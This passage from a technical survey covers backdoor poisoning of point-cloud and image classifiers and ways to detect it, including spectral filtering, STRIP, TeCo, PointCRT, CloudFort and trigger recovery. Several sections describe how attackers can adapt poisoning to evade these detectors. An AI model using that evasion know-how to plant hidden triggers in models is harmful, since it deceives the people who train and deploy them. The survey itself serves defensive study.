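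Tran and colleagues prove that the filter works for $p$ below one half if $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/p$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance within either group. This means that some threshold has less than a share $p$ of the clean samples above it and less than a share $p$ of the poisoned samples below it. The condition is stricter than necessary. In the example, it requires a shift of about 11 at a 10% share, although a shift of 5 is enough. But it shows how detection gets harder as poison becomes rarer, since dividing $p$ by 100 multiplies the required shift by 10.

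The filter worked well on images. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, using a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. The filter missed 0 to 57 of the 250 poisoned images and 0 to 7 of the 500. Networks retrained on the filtered data gave triggered images the attacker's label at most 1.5 percentage points more often than a network trained on clean data. Their accuracy on clean images stayed between 92.2% and 93.0%, even though the filter removed about 15% of the training set when 500 images had been added.

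The filter seems to work better when the network has learned the backdoor well. The attack that left 57 images behind had succeeded only 74% of the time, while attacks at the same poison rate that succeeded more than 98% of the time left none. Networks also amplify the trigger, which explains why the same procedure failed on raw pixels. To test whether greater natural variety would hide the poison, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets". The filter still removed every poisoned image from that class in all eight runs.

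*SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses the method in a defence for federated learning, where several parties train a model together without pooling their data. Its version flags samples that score well above the mean rather than removing a fixed number.

### Clustering and whitening

Activation clustering, another early defence, also works on one label at a time. It takes the activations of the last hidden layer, reduces them to a few dimensions and uses the k-means algorithm to split them into two groups. The algorithm produces two groups even when the class is clean, so the defender needs a further test to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. A common test compares the sizes of the groups, because a clean class tends to split into groups of similar size, while a poisoned class should split into a large clean group and a small poisoned one.

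Unpoisoned classes can fail this test too. Xiang and colleagues merged cars, vans and trucks in KITTI into a single "vehicle" class, in which a small, distinct group of trucks could look much like poisoned samples. Finding two kinds of object under one label therefore doesn't show that an attacker added one of them.

SPECTRE, a later method, addresses the problem in the 1% row of the table. Before looking for the direction of greatest variance, it whitens the features, which means rescaling them so that clean data would have the same variance in every direction:

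$$\tilde R(x_i) = \hat\Sigma_{\text{clean}}^{-1/2}\,\big(R(x_i)-\hat\mu_{\text{clean}}\big).$$

In the example, whitening reduces the variance of 2 to 1, so the largest variance is now the one along the trigger's axis, at about 1.25. Poisoned samples then score about 25 on average, and clean samples about 1.

However, the defender doesn't know which samples are clean. Whitening with the covariance of all the samples would set the variance to 1 in every direction, including the trigger's, and erase the signal. SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean mean and covariance with robust statistics, which limit the influence of a small group of outliers. Qi, Xie and colleagues note that SPECTRE and a related method, SCAn, are claimed to catch nearly all poison with negligible false alarms, even at very low poison rates.

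### Small classes in 3D datasets

These filters depend on the share of a label's samples that are poisoned, which can be very different from the poison rate of the whole dataset. PCBA, the cluster attack by Xiang and colleagues, added 15 point clouds to ModelNet40. These were only 0.17% of the training set but about 6% of an average-sized class, which would be enough to expose the poison in the example above.

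A higher poison rate can help the attacker. Ning and colleagues used a rate of 5% when they compared attacks, including on ModelNet40. Its training set has 9,843 clouds, so about 490 would carry the trigger and the target label, while an average class has about 246 clean clouds. Roughly two thirds of the clouds with the target label would then be poisoned. As in the last row of the table, spectral scoring would remove clean clouds first, and a rule that flags the smaller cluster would flag the clean one. A defender who checks class sizes should easily notice that the target class is three times its expected size.

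Small classes also make the covariance hard to estimate. PointNet's last hidden layer has 256 features, and the average class in PCBA's training set has about 221 clean clouds. If the features were independent and normally distributed with a true variance of 1 in every direction, the largest measured variance would still be about 4.3 by chance, so a real increase from 1 to 1.25 would be undetectable. Whitening also requires first reducing the number of features, because 221 samples can't determine a 256 × 256 covariance matrix, and the reduction may discard the trigger's direction.

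Tran and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version of their guarantee, which requires the number of samples per label to grow in proportion to $d \log n / p$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of samples. With 256 features and a 6% share, $d/p$ alone is over 4,000. The filter may well work with fewer samples, but the proof doesn't cover classes as small as these.

The fixed removal quota also discards many clean samples. A defender who correctly guessed that ModelNet40 contained 15 poisoned clouds would remove 22 or 23 from each of the 40 classes. That is about 900 clouds, or a tenth of the training set, and at least 98% of them would be clean.

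### Tests on point clouds

The published evidence on 3D data is thin and unfavourable to these filters. Xiang and colleagues state that methods which search the training set for poisoned samples, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, are not effective against point-cloud backdoors. Their evidence comes from a single case, the chair-to-toilet attack on PointNet with a plain sphere as the trigger. They plotted features from the last hidden layer, which activation clustering also uses, in two dimensions and found that the poisoned chairs overlapped with the clean toilets.

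Poisoned and clean samples that overlap in two dimensions may still be separable in the other 254. In the 1% example, a plot of the two directions with the most variance could easily leave out the direction that separates them. The researchers did not report how many poisoned clouds a filter would catch, so the plot shows only that any separation is not obvious.

PCBA is probably still harder to separate than a pixel pattern on a photograph. The attacker uses a separately trained classifier to place the cluster where it makes the chairs look more like the target class. Xiang and colleagues say this pushes the poisoned clouds towards typical clouds of that class, which makes the backdoor easier to learn. It could also bring the poisoned features closer to the clean ones and so reduce $\Delta$. Xiang and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to the filters' dependence on the classifier's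 architecture, but they did not test either explanation.

Ning and colleagues tested spectral scores on SRBA, the attack that shifts surface normals or laser intensity without changing the coordinates. They randomly selected 3,000 benign and 500 poisoned samples from each of ModelNet10 and KITTI and plotted histograms of their scores. The benign and poisoned scores overlapped with no clear separation, and they concluded that the method fails against SRBA.

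This evidence is weaker than it looks. ModelNet10 has 4,899 objects, and its largest class has fewer than 1,000, so the 3,000 benign samples almost certainly came from several classes. But the method is designed to score one label at a time. In a mixed pool, the direction of greatest variance probably reflects the differences between beds, chairs and toilets, and poisoned point clouds would fall among the clean ones even if they formed a separate group within the target label. At a 5% poison rate, poisoned samples would make up about a third of an average ModelNet10 label, so a test on the target label alone should have favoured the defender. Ning and colleagues give no AUROC or count of removed samples that would settle the matter.

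### Autoencoders

Autoencoders learn to rebuild shapes from compressed vectors, called codes, and need no labels. In *Information Blackhole*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make an autoencoder rebuild any triggered object as a shape the attacker chooses, such as a monitor, while it rebuilds clean objects normally. They poisoned 10% of the training point clouds, using three triggers from earlier attacks on classifiers. Their attacker also controls training, so the threat is mainly to people who download an encoder.

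They found that poisoned codes do not form one uniform group. Triggered chairs lie near other triggered chairs, and triggered tables near other triggered tables, so the codes form subclusters by source category. The researchers model each poisoned code as

$$z = z_{\text{target}} + a_c + \text{noise},$$

where $a_c$ is an offset left over from the original category $c$. A classifier can discard this information once it has chosen a label, but an autoencoder normally needs it to rebuild the object. In a triggered input, the leftover shape competes with the trigger, and the output may drift back towards the original object.

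The position of the poisoned codes relative to clean ones depends on the trigger. Poisoned codes were clearly separate from the clean ones with PointBA-I's added ball, but lay inside or close to the clean regions with IRBA, which bends the object smoothly. This suggests that a detector based on separation would work better against the ball than against IRBA, as outlier filters do. These results come from t-SNE plots, which preserve neighbourhoods better than distances, so they don't reliably show how large the difference is.

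Yang and colleagues then added a term to the attacker's training objective that pushes the centred distribution of poisoned codes towards a single Gaussian, which weakened the subclusters. They measured this by comparing the distances between category centres among clean codes with the corresponding distances among poisoned codes. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances fell in most settings, though it barely changed for IRBA on ModelNet10. The attack also became more accurate. On ShapeNetPart, another benchmark of 3D objects, the average distance between IRBA's output and the intended shape fell from 22.1 to 13.8 (in thousandths), while the reconstruction error on clean objects rose from 5.9 to 6.5.

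Removing the subclusters doesn't necessarily hide the poison. The added term reduces the spread within the poisoned group ($\Sigma_{\text{poison}}$ in the covariance formula), but it does not constrain $\Delta$ or move the group towards the clean codes. With PointBA-I, the poisoned codes stayed apart from the clean ones and became more compact, which could make them easier to find. But a detector that looked for copies of the category structure within a suspicious region would lose its signal.

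Yang and colleagues didn't run a detector on the codes before or after this change. They designed the extra term to make the attack more reliable rather than harder to detect, and they suggest that the pattern in the codes could help people audit suspect models. An auditor would need some triggered inputs to see that pattern, and someone who downloads only the encoder doesn't have any. A trainer with the poisoned data would have triggered inputs, but would need a way to score codes without grouping them by label.

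### Attacks that remove the separation

Attackers who control training have for some time been able to hide poison in feature space by adding a penalty for separation between poisoned and clean samples to the training objective. Qi, Xie and colleagues asked whether someone who can only contribute data could do the same. They designed attacks on image classifiers to counter both of the causes they proposed for the separation.

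In an ordinary dirty-label attack, every training sample with the trigger has the target label, so the trigger alone predicts that label. Qi, Xie and colleagues gave some triggered samples their correct labels. A network that relied only on the trigger would misclassify these samples, so it has to combine the trigger with other features of the image. This makes the representations of poisoned samples more like those of ordinary ones.

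The correctly labelled samples also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses weaker, partial versions of the trigger in the training data and the full version when attacking the finished model. The partial versions differ between samples, so the poisoned features scatter instead of forming a compact cluster. In the covariance formula, the attack reduces $\Delta$ and spreads the remaining difference over several directions. The researchers report that their attacks bypass existing defences based on latent separation while keeping a high success rate and losing very little clean accuracy.

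This shows that backdoors often cause separation but don't require it. It doesn't show how easily the method carries over to point clouds. An attacker can weaken a ball-of-points trigger by using fewer points, and Ning and colleagues found that SRBA still succeeded about 80% of the time when it shifted the features of only 100 points. A small rotation is harder to divide into varied parts. The attack also puts the trigger into more training samples, some of them in other classes, so detection methods that look for a repeated pattern have more examples to use.

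Clean-label poisoning also weakens the assumption. The poisoned tables in a clean-label attack really are tables, so they share most of their features with the clean ones. Only the trigger and any distortion the attacker has added contribute to $\Delta$, since there are no chairs mislabelled as tables. A feature-space filter may still work if the network represents the trigger strongly enough to separate the two groups. But the argument of Tran and colleagues relies on a mislabelled group whose only link to the label is the trigger, and a clean-label attack has no such group. The clean-label attack that Li and colleagues tested also succeeded far less often than their dirty-label one, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that a weakly learned backdoor may be harder to find.

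### Looking beyond one layer

A defender who doesn't find two clusters in the last hidden layer may just have measured separation badly. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue this about whole models in *BARBIE*. They think backdoored models do differ from clean ones in latent separability, but that clustering and distances between feature vectors are unreliable measures of it.

FLARE, an image defence, collects unusual activations from every hidden layer, because the layer that best separates poisoned from clean samples varies between attacks. It then divides the entire dataset into two clusters and treats the more stable one as poisoned. Because it clusters all labels together, it can also handle attacks with many target classes. Its developers tested it on 22 attacks.

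Activation-gradient detection computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to each sample's activations, then compares the directions of these gradients within each class. The directions vary more in the target class than in clean classes, and the gradients of poisoned samples tend to point in a different direction from those of clean samples. The defender can therefore identify the target class first and search only there, instead of removing samples from all 40 classes of ModelNet40.

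Both methods come from work on image classifiers that included no tests on point clouds. Using more layers seems particularly suitable for PointNet, because every trigger point still has its own feature vector before max pooling, while the usual filters use a layer after the pooling.

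## Disturbing an input to see whether its prediction holds

A feature-space filter compares many samples that share a label, but a defender screening inputs to a deployed classifier sees one point cloud at a time. They can make damaged copies of the cloud, run the classifier on each copy and see when the label changes. In the chair-and-table example, the classifier should stop labeling a clean chair "chair" once enough of its legs and back are gone. If the attacker's cluster is beside the chair, the classifier may keep the label "table" when the legs are damaged but switch to "chair" as soon as the cluster is damaged.

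Several detectors are based on the assumption that damaging an input affects a trigger differently from an object's natural features, so the prediction for a triggered input shows an abnormal pattern of stability. The detectors differ in which pattern they treat as abnormal.

### Blending in other samples

STRIP treats too much stability as the warning sign. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, designed it for images. The defender blends the incoming image with $N$ clean images, one at a time, and measures how uncertain the classifier is about each blend. If $y_{n,c}$ is the probability it gives to class $c$ for blend $n$, the score is the average entropy

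$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} y_{n,c}\log_2 y_{n,c}.$$

Blending a clean image with another should confuse the classifier and give a high score. If the image contains a strong trigger, the classifier keeps predicting the target class whatever the defender blends in, so the score stays low.

Suppose a classifier knows four classes and the defender makes three blends. For a clean input, the probabilities might be (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Their entropies are 1, 1.36 and 2 bits, so $H$ is 1.45. For a triggered input, each blend might give (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), so $H$ would be 0.24.

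The formula measures uncertainty within each prediction rather than disagreement between predictions. If a classifier assigned every blend to a different class with high confidence, the score would also be near zero. STRIP therefore works only if blending makes the classifier's predictions for clean inputs uncertain.

To set the threshold, the defender computes $H$ for some clean images, fits a normal distribution to the values and picks the point below which, say, 1% of clean images should fall. With this setting and 100 blends per image, STRIP missed 1.85% of handwritten digits that carried a small square. It missed no triggered images in four other tests, which used different triggers and included small photographs and traffic signs.

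STRIP depends on the trigger working on every class. Gao, Xu and colleagues also trained a backdoor for seven source classes of CIFAR-10. It succeeded on 98.2% of triggered images from those classes, but on fewer than 20% of those from two other classes. The triggered images still had a different distribution of entropies from clean ones, but a defender without triggered examples would not know where to set the threshold. The researchers concluded that STRIP is ineffective in this case. PCBA, the cluster attack on point clouds, uses a single source class, but its trigger may also work on others. To confine a trigger to its source class, an attacker normally has to add correctly labelled triggered samples from other classes, and PCBA adds none.

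### Triggers that do not survive blending

The natural equivalent of blending for point clouds is to combine the points of two clouds. If PointNet's pooled features are $u$ for one cloud and $v$ for the other, max pooling gives the combined cloud the elementwise maximum, $\max(u, v)$. A trigger point that supplied the maximum for a feature still supplies it unless a point from the second cloud has a larger value. A trigger made of an added ball of points should therefore survive blending.

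Ning and colleagues confirmed this for PointBA-I, whose triggered clouds STRIP could tell apart from clean ones. STRIP could not detect their own attack, SRBA, which shifts surface normals or laser intensity, because the entropies of triggered and clean clouds had nearly identical distributions. The researchers explain that combining the clouds disrupts SRBA's trigger, so the predictions vary as they would for a clean input.

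It is less clear why the trigger stops working, since the shifted points are still in the combined cloud and can still supply maxima. The network may recognise SRBA partly by the absence of ordinary values, and the second cloud restores those values.

Fragile image triggers can even reverse STRIP's signal. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured STRIP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 as 0.395 against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image, and 0.283 against an attack that generates a separate trigger for each image. Values below 0.5 mean that triggered images tended to have higher entropy than clean ones, so STRIP would rank many triggered images among the safest inputs.

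A trigger that covers the whole input can survive disturbance. Gao, Xu and colleagues overlaid a faint cartoon on entire images, and STRIP separated all the triggered images from the clean ones. The margin was narrow, though. The lowest entropy among clean images was 0.0035, and the highest among triggered images was 0.0024.

### Comparing kinds of damage

TeCo, a method from Liu and colleagues, looks for inputs whose predicted labels are more stable under some kinds of image corruption than others. It doesn't rely on triggers being unusually stable. TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as added noise, at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest severity that changes the label, or 6 if none does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

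Clean images tend to fail at similar severities under most corruptions. A triggered image may withstand some corruptions completely and lose its trigger immediately under others, so the severities at which it fails have a larger standard deviation. TeCo needs only the predicted labels, while STRIP needs probabilities and a supply of clean images.

Across seven attacks, five image datasets and four network designs, TeCo averaged an AUROC of 0.943. In the WaNet test where STRIP scored 0.395, TeCo scored 0.915. Choosing a threshold without any data is harder. When Liu and colleagues fixed the threshold at 1 for every attack and dataset, TeCo classified about 79% of inputs correctly.

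TeCo misses triggers that are strong enough to survive every corruption. All 15 numbers are then 6 and their standard deviation is zero, so the input looks clean.

### PointCRT

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PointCRT*, found that detectors of this kind from image research were not effective on point clouds. Their own method keeps the separate severities instead of reducing them to one number. For a classifier $f$, a cloud $x$ and a corruption $c_{k,s}$ of kind $k$ and severity $s$, each element of the score vector is

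$$r_k(x) = \min\{\,s : f(c_{k,s}(x)) \neq f(x)\,\}.$$

The corruptions are based on ModelNet40-C, a benchmark of damaged point clouds. It has 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severity levels, in three groups. The first group changes the density of points, for example by hiding part of the object or cutting pieces out. The second adds noise by moving points or scattering new ones in the background. The third transforms the shape through rotation, shearing or smooth bending.

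A second, nonlinear classifier then labels the vector $(r_1, \dots, r_K)$ as normal or abnormal. The published code requires XGBoost, a library for combining many small decision trees, so this classifier is probably an XGBoost model.

The table gives invented severities at which the labels of three chairs change under five kinds of damage, with 6 for a label that never changes. The last row shows the standard deviation for each chair, which TeCo would use as the chair's score.

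| Damage (illustrative) | Clean chair | Chair with a sturdy added ball | Chair with a fragile trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing pieces | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Small random movements of points | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Background points | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Rotation | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Bending | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.49 | 0.40 | 1.83 |

TeCo would catch the fragile trigger but rate the chair with the ball as slightly less suspicious than the clean one. The full vectors make both triggered chairs easy to tell from the clean chair. The second classifier should be nonlinear because one triggered chair is more stable than the clean chair under every kind of damage, while the other is more stable under some kinds and less stable under others. Decision trees can flag both a cloud whose prediction holds under every kind of damage and one whose prediction changes at the first small movement.

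PointCRT's developers say it makes no assumption about the trigger, and it has no rule specifying the trigger's shape, size or position. But its classifier must be trained on examples of both clean and triggered vectors, so its decision boundary depends on the triggers used to produce those examples. The instructions published with the PointCRT code begin by generating triggered samples and training a backdoored model. They do not specify which samples train the detector.

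A defender could follow the same steps with known attacks and apply the resulting detector to a suspect model. This might work because, according to Hu and colleagues, the stability of clean samples changes little across backdoored models. But the detector would still learn what triggered clouds look like from the attacks the defender chose, so a test that uses the same trigger in training and evaluation would be easier than detecting an unknown one. Lan, Yang and colleagues (2024) also point out in *CloudFort* that PointCRT needs clean reference samples, so it is unsuitable for someone who has only a poisoned dataset.

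*PointCRT* reports averages above 0.934 for AUC (also called AUROC) and above 0.864 for F1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggered inputs that the detector catches. On ModelNet40, the method improved on earlier detectors by 18% to 28%. The code also supports ShapeNetPart, and its worked example uses PCBA on PointNet.

An AUC of 0.934 still allows many false alarms. If the scores of clean and triggered clouds were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that caught 95% of triggered clouds would also flag about 31% of clean ones.

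### Triggers spread over the object

Feng and colleagues, who developed the patch-based attack SPBA, tested PointCRT against five attacks. They also tested FLARE, which clusters unusual activations from all layers, on DGCNN classifiers trained on poisoned ModelNet40 data. The table includes IBAPC, which makes small changes across the whole object.

| Attack | Trigger | PointCRT AUC | PointCRT F1 | Poisoned training clouds found by FLARE |
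|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointBA-I | Added ball | 0.975 | 0.959 | 57% |
| IRBA | Smooth bending | 0.958 | 0.940 | 48% |
| IBAPC | Small changes across the object | 0.929 | 0.928 | 38% |
| SPBA | Fine changes in selected patches | 0.879 | 0.878 | 30% |
| PointBA-O | Rotation by 10° | 0.778 | 0.729 | 62% |

PointCRT can detect some triggers that are spread over the whole object. It detected IRBA, which bends the whole shape, almost as well as the compact ball. SPBA, which changes about 44% of the points, was harder to detect, and the rotation was hardest. If the scores are normally distributed, catching 95% of the rotated clouds would mean flagging about 71% of clean ones.

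In Feng and colleagues' ModelNet40 tests, PointBA-O succeeded 95.7% of the time on average, compared with 97.6% for SPBA. Their reason for playing down the rotation result, that PointBA-O is a weak attack, is therefore not convincing. The angle may be hard to separate from the object's natural features because damage that obscures the shape also obscures its orientation. However, FLARE found a larger share of the poisoned samples for the rotation than for any other attack, which suggests that the two detectors respond to different things.

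Whether a trigger is fragile depends on the disturbance, so SRBA might be easier to detect with PointCRT than with STRIP. Most of PointCRT's corruptions act on coordinates, which SRBA's trigger does not depend on. A triggered cloud could therefore keep the target label under much stronger corruption than it takes to change a clean cloud's label, and PointCRT could flag this as abnormal. Ning and colleagues describe both methods as relying on robust triggers, but of the two they tested only STRIP.

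### Removing one octant at a time

CloudFort uses the same principle to correct the classifier's answer. Lan and colleagues divide the space around the object into octants with three perpendicular planes and make eight partial clouds, each missing one octant. They repeat this with the planes rotated by 45° about each of the three axes in turn. This gives four groups of eight partial clouds, and the classifier labels all 32.

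An ordinary majority vote would fail. Suppose a chair carries a compact cluster that makes the classifier answer "table". In each group, only one partial cloud lacks the cluster, so ideally the result is 28 votes for "table" and four for "chair". Lan and colleagues therefore use a different rule. They count the groups that contain more than one label, $\gamma$, and the distinct labels overall, $\delta$. The rule signals a trigger if

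$$(\gamma = 3 \text{ and } \delta < 4)\quad\text{or}\quad(\gamma = 4 \text{ and } \delta < 5).$$

CloudFort then returns the label whose number of votes is closest to four. In the example, $\gamma$ is 4 and $\delta$ is 2, so it returns "chair". If the rule doesn't signal a trigger, CloudFort returns the classifier's original label for the complete cloud.

The researchers tested the method on PCBA with a 32-point cluster, using eight pairs of source and target classes from ModelNet40. For seven pairs, the method reduced the attack success rate to between 0% and 14% on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, and gave at least 75% of the triggered clouds their true label. It failed on the eighth pair, in which the attacker wanted cars labelled as plants, and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time on PointNet, 76% on PointNet++ and 63% on DGCNN.

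Lan and colleagues suggest that cars and plants have similar features. When they kept cars as the source class but changed the target class, the success rate on PointNet was only 6% for flower pots and 18% for bathtubs. Their evidence for the similarity itself is weaker, since it consists of a two-dimensional plot in which one car lies among the plants.

CloudFort doesn't need clean reference data, and its rule checks each input for a trigger. But the researchers measured how often the final labels were right, not how often the rule correctly identified a trigger. The model might label a clean table a desk whenever one particular corner is missing, which would produce the same pattern of votes as a trigger.

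CloudFort changes a label only after signalling a trigger, so any accuracy it loses on clean clouds must come from false alarms. The size of that loss gives a rough idea of how often they happen. Lan and colleagues' PointNet classifiers were 79.4% to 82.3% accurate with CloudFort, while Xiang and colleagues' backdoored PointNets were about 88.6% accurate without a defence. If Lan and colleagues' classifiers were also about 88.6% accurate without CloudFort, it must have raised false alarms on at least 6% to 9% of clean clouds. Even a correct alarm identifies only an input with a trigger, so the defender would still have to find the poisoned training examples.

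The method also works only if the trigger fits mostly within one octant. Bending, rotation, SPBA's patches and SRBA's scattered points all affect several octants, so every partial cloud may keep the attacker's label. In that case $\gamma$ is zero, and CloudFort returns the wrong answer without detecting a trigger. A compact cluster could cause the same problem if it sat near the centre of the object, where the planes would split it in all four groups.

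### Attackers who know about the test

An attacker can train a model to respond to disturbed triggered inputs as it does to disturbed clean ones. Gao, Xu and colleagues tried this against STRIP by adding blended copies of triggered images, with random labels, to the training data. The entropies of clean and triggered images then overlapped, and the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. But the entropy of clean images also rose above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, so a defender who checked some clean images would notice the problem. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposed extra training terms that match the two entropy distributions more closely, so that a threshold can't separate them.

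Liu and colleagues tested TeCo against attackers who control training and penalise any difference in stability between clean and triggered images. For a simple patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.911 to between 0.576 and 0.675, but it also damaged the backdoor or the model's accuracy. The researchers conclude that attackers can only partly avoid TeCo, and not without such damage.

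For SSBA, an attack with an invisible trigger that differs for each image, one version reduced TeCo's AUROC from 0.868 to 0.591. The attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time, and clean accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 89.8%. The same approach did not work on two other image datasets, where TeCo's AUROC stayed at about 0.91.

Feng and colleagues did not design SPBA to evade PointCRT, so their results do not show how well PointCRT would handle an attacker who knew about it. Gao, Xia and Pan (2025) come closer to this problem with the attack in *Affinity Backdoor Attacks in Point Clouds*. They observe that triggered clouds are more likely than clean ones to change label when damaged, and tend to return to their true class. They attribute this to triggered clouds lying closer to the classifier's decision boundary. STRIP assumes the opposite, but PointCRT could still use these label changes as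 a sign of a trigger.

Their attack makes the trigger more resistant to damage. PointCRT would lose its signal if this made triggered clouds about as stable as clean ones, but they would again be distinguishable if it made them much more stable. To evade PointCRT, an attacker therefore has to match the stability of clean clouds under each kind of damage, which is harder than making the trigger robust.

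### The cost of repeated predictions

All these methods run the classifier many times for each input. STRIP can be fairly fast. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough to separate the tested images perfectly and took about 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 milliseconds for the original prediction. TeCo may need up to 75 extra predictions, and PointCRT would need the same number if it used all 15 corruptions at five severities. Both can stop testing a corruption once the label changes, so the most stable inputs take the longest.

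Defenders can run these tests with fewer predictions. Liu and colleagues found that TeCo still performed well with fewer severities. CloudFort needs 32 extra predictions, but a version with one group of eight kept the attack success rate at or below 15% for the seven pairs that the full method handled. This version was less accurate on clean clouds, with accuracy as low as 72.1%, so the additional groups mainly help avoid false alarms.

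At ten LiDAR sweeps a second, 75 extra predictions per sweep would mean 750 a second. The tests would also need a different definition of stability, because a driving model returns a set of boxes rather than one label. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) studies how to screen inputs to this kind of model.

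## Recovering the trigger from a trained point-cloud classifier

Trigger recovery, also called reverse engineering or trigger inversion, means searching a trained model for a pattern that acts as a trigger. Someone who has downloaded a classifier might use this search to check for a backdoor before anyone submits a triggered input.

The defender looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel most objects of a class, and treats an unusually small one as evidence of an attack. This assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut between classes. Making a clean classifier label most chairs "table" should take a large change, but a few points in the right place can be enough if the classifier has a backdoor.

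### Neural Cleanse

This approach comes from image research. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern covers the original image $x$:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta .$$

Mask values run from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it). For each possible target label $t$, the defender adjusts $m$ and $\Delta$ to minimise

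$$\sum_x \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The first term falls as the classifier gives more images the label $t$. The second is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels the trigger replaces. The software varies $\lambda$ to keep the trigger working on more than 99% of the clean images.

The defender has one trigger size per label and looks for an abnormally small one. Suppose the triggers for five labels are 12, 60, 70, 80 and 90 pixels. The median is 70, and the median distance from it is 10. Multiplying 10 by 1.4826 gives about 14.8, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The first trigger is 58 pixels below the median, so its label has an anomaly index of $58/14.8 = 3.9$. Neural Cleanse flags small triggers with an index above 2.

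All six backdoored models in the main tests had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts were below 2. In two backdoored face-recognition models, the method also flagged labels that the attacker had not targeted, 23 in one model and one in the other. To repair the models, Wang and colleagues stamped the recovered triggers onto correctly labelled images and trained the models further, which reduced the attack success rate from at least 97% to at most 6.7%.

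The search does not carry over to point clouds, which lack the fixed grid that a mask needs. PCBA, the cluster attack on point clouds, also adds points to an object instead of overwriting part of it. Counting inserted points is not a useful substitute for counting altered pixels, because the count is the same wherever the points lie. Point coordinates also lack the fixed limits that pixel values have. Wang and colleagues expected other kinds of data to need a new description of the attack and a new measure of how vulnerable a label is.

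### One search per source class

Xiang and colleagues' detector for PCBA inserts a single point and measures its distance from the object. One point is enough because the trigger cluster's location matters much more than its shape. Distance is a sensible measure because the PCBA attacker puts the cluster close to the object, where it could pass for something physical, such as a ball carried by a pedestrian. In a clean classifier, for most pairs of classes, a point should have to lie farther away to fool the classifier on most objects.

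For a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, the defender would ideally solve

$$\min_{c}\sum_{X\in D_s} d(c,X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{X\in D_s}\mathbf 1\big[f(X\cup\{c\})=t\big]\ge\pi .$$

Here $D_s$ is the defender's set of clean clouds from class $s$, and $d(c,X)$ is the distance from the inserted point $c$ to the nearest point of cloud $X$. The constraint requires a share $\pi$ of the clouds, such as 90%, to receive the label $t$.

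This problem is hard to solve directly. The constraint counts labels, and moving the point slightly usually changes none of them, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. Many class pairs may also have no suitable location nearby. For example, a single point close to a chair is unlikely to make the classifier label the chair an aeroplane. Many of the searches over ModelNet40's $40\times39 = 1{,}560$ ordered class pairs could therefore fail.

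The detector therefore runs one search per source class, 40 in all, and accepts any wrong label. It minimises

$$l(c)=\sum_{X\in D_s}\Big[h_s(X\cup\{c\})-\max_{k\ne s}h_k(X\cup\{c\})\Big]+\lambda\sum_{X\in D_s}d(c,X),$$

where $h_k$ is the classifier's raw score for class $k$, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The bracket is the correct class's lead over its closest rival. If a chair scores 6 for "chair" and 4 for "table", the lead is 2. If the inserted point changes these scores to 4 and 7, the lead is −3 and the label is wrong. The last term pulls the point towards the objects.

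The search starts at a random location and moves the point a little at each step. If the classifier mislabels at least 90% of the clouds after a move, the search multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.5, which draws the point closer, and saves the location if it is the closest successful one so far. Otherwise it divides $\lambda$ by 1.5, which gives more weight to changing labels. Xiang and colleagues allowed 3,000 steps and kept the best result from ten random starts.

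The estimated target class $\hat t(s)$ is then the most common label among the mislabelled clouds, even if it falls short of a majority. For example, if the best point changes the labels of nine chairs out of ten, seven to "table" and two to "desk", $\hat t(s)$ is "table".

Searching by source class also suits a backdoor that works on only one class. The standard Neural Cleanse search optimizes a trigger to work on images of every other class, so it could miss one that affects only chairs. To handle this case, Wang and colleagues searched every pair of classes, which worked in a test on handwritten digits but multiplied the computation by the number of labels.

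A search that accepts any wrong label, however, tends to find the nearest change that causes a misclassification, which may not be the attacker's trigger. If a point that makes the classifier label chairs as stools lies closer than the attacker's cluster, which makes it label them as tables, the search could settle on that point and never find the cluster.

### Intrinsic backdoors

A clean classifier can have the same weakness. It might label a stool as a chair if one point is added at the height of a backrest, and the same location might work for most stools. Xiang and colleagues call this an intrinsic backdoor, meaning a location close to most objects of one class where an inserted point makes the classifier assign them to another class. Intrinsic backdoors are one example of natural features that act like triggers.

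They expect an intrinsic backdoor to differ from a planted one in two ways. Its location should also be close to objects of the target class, since the extra point imitates part of them. In the stool example, the point lies where real chairs have a backrest. An intrinsic backdoor may also have several possible locations, because a point at the left or right end of the missing backrest could work equally well, while a planted backdoor depends on the one location that the attacker chose.

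To check for the second difference, the detector repeats the search for each cloud separately, with the estimated target class fixed:

$$\tilde l(c)=h_s(X\cup\{c\})-h_{\hat t(s)}(X\cup\{c\})+\lambda\, d(c,X).$$

These individual searches should end near the location that works for the whole class if the backdoor was planted, but may end in different places if it is intrinsic. Searching ten clouds from each of 40 classes adds 400 searches to the original 40.

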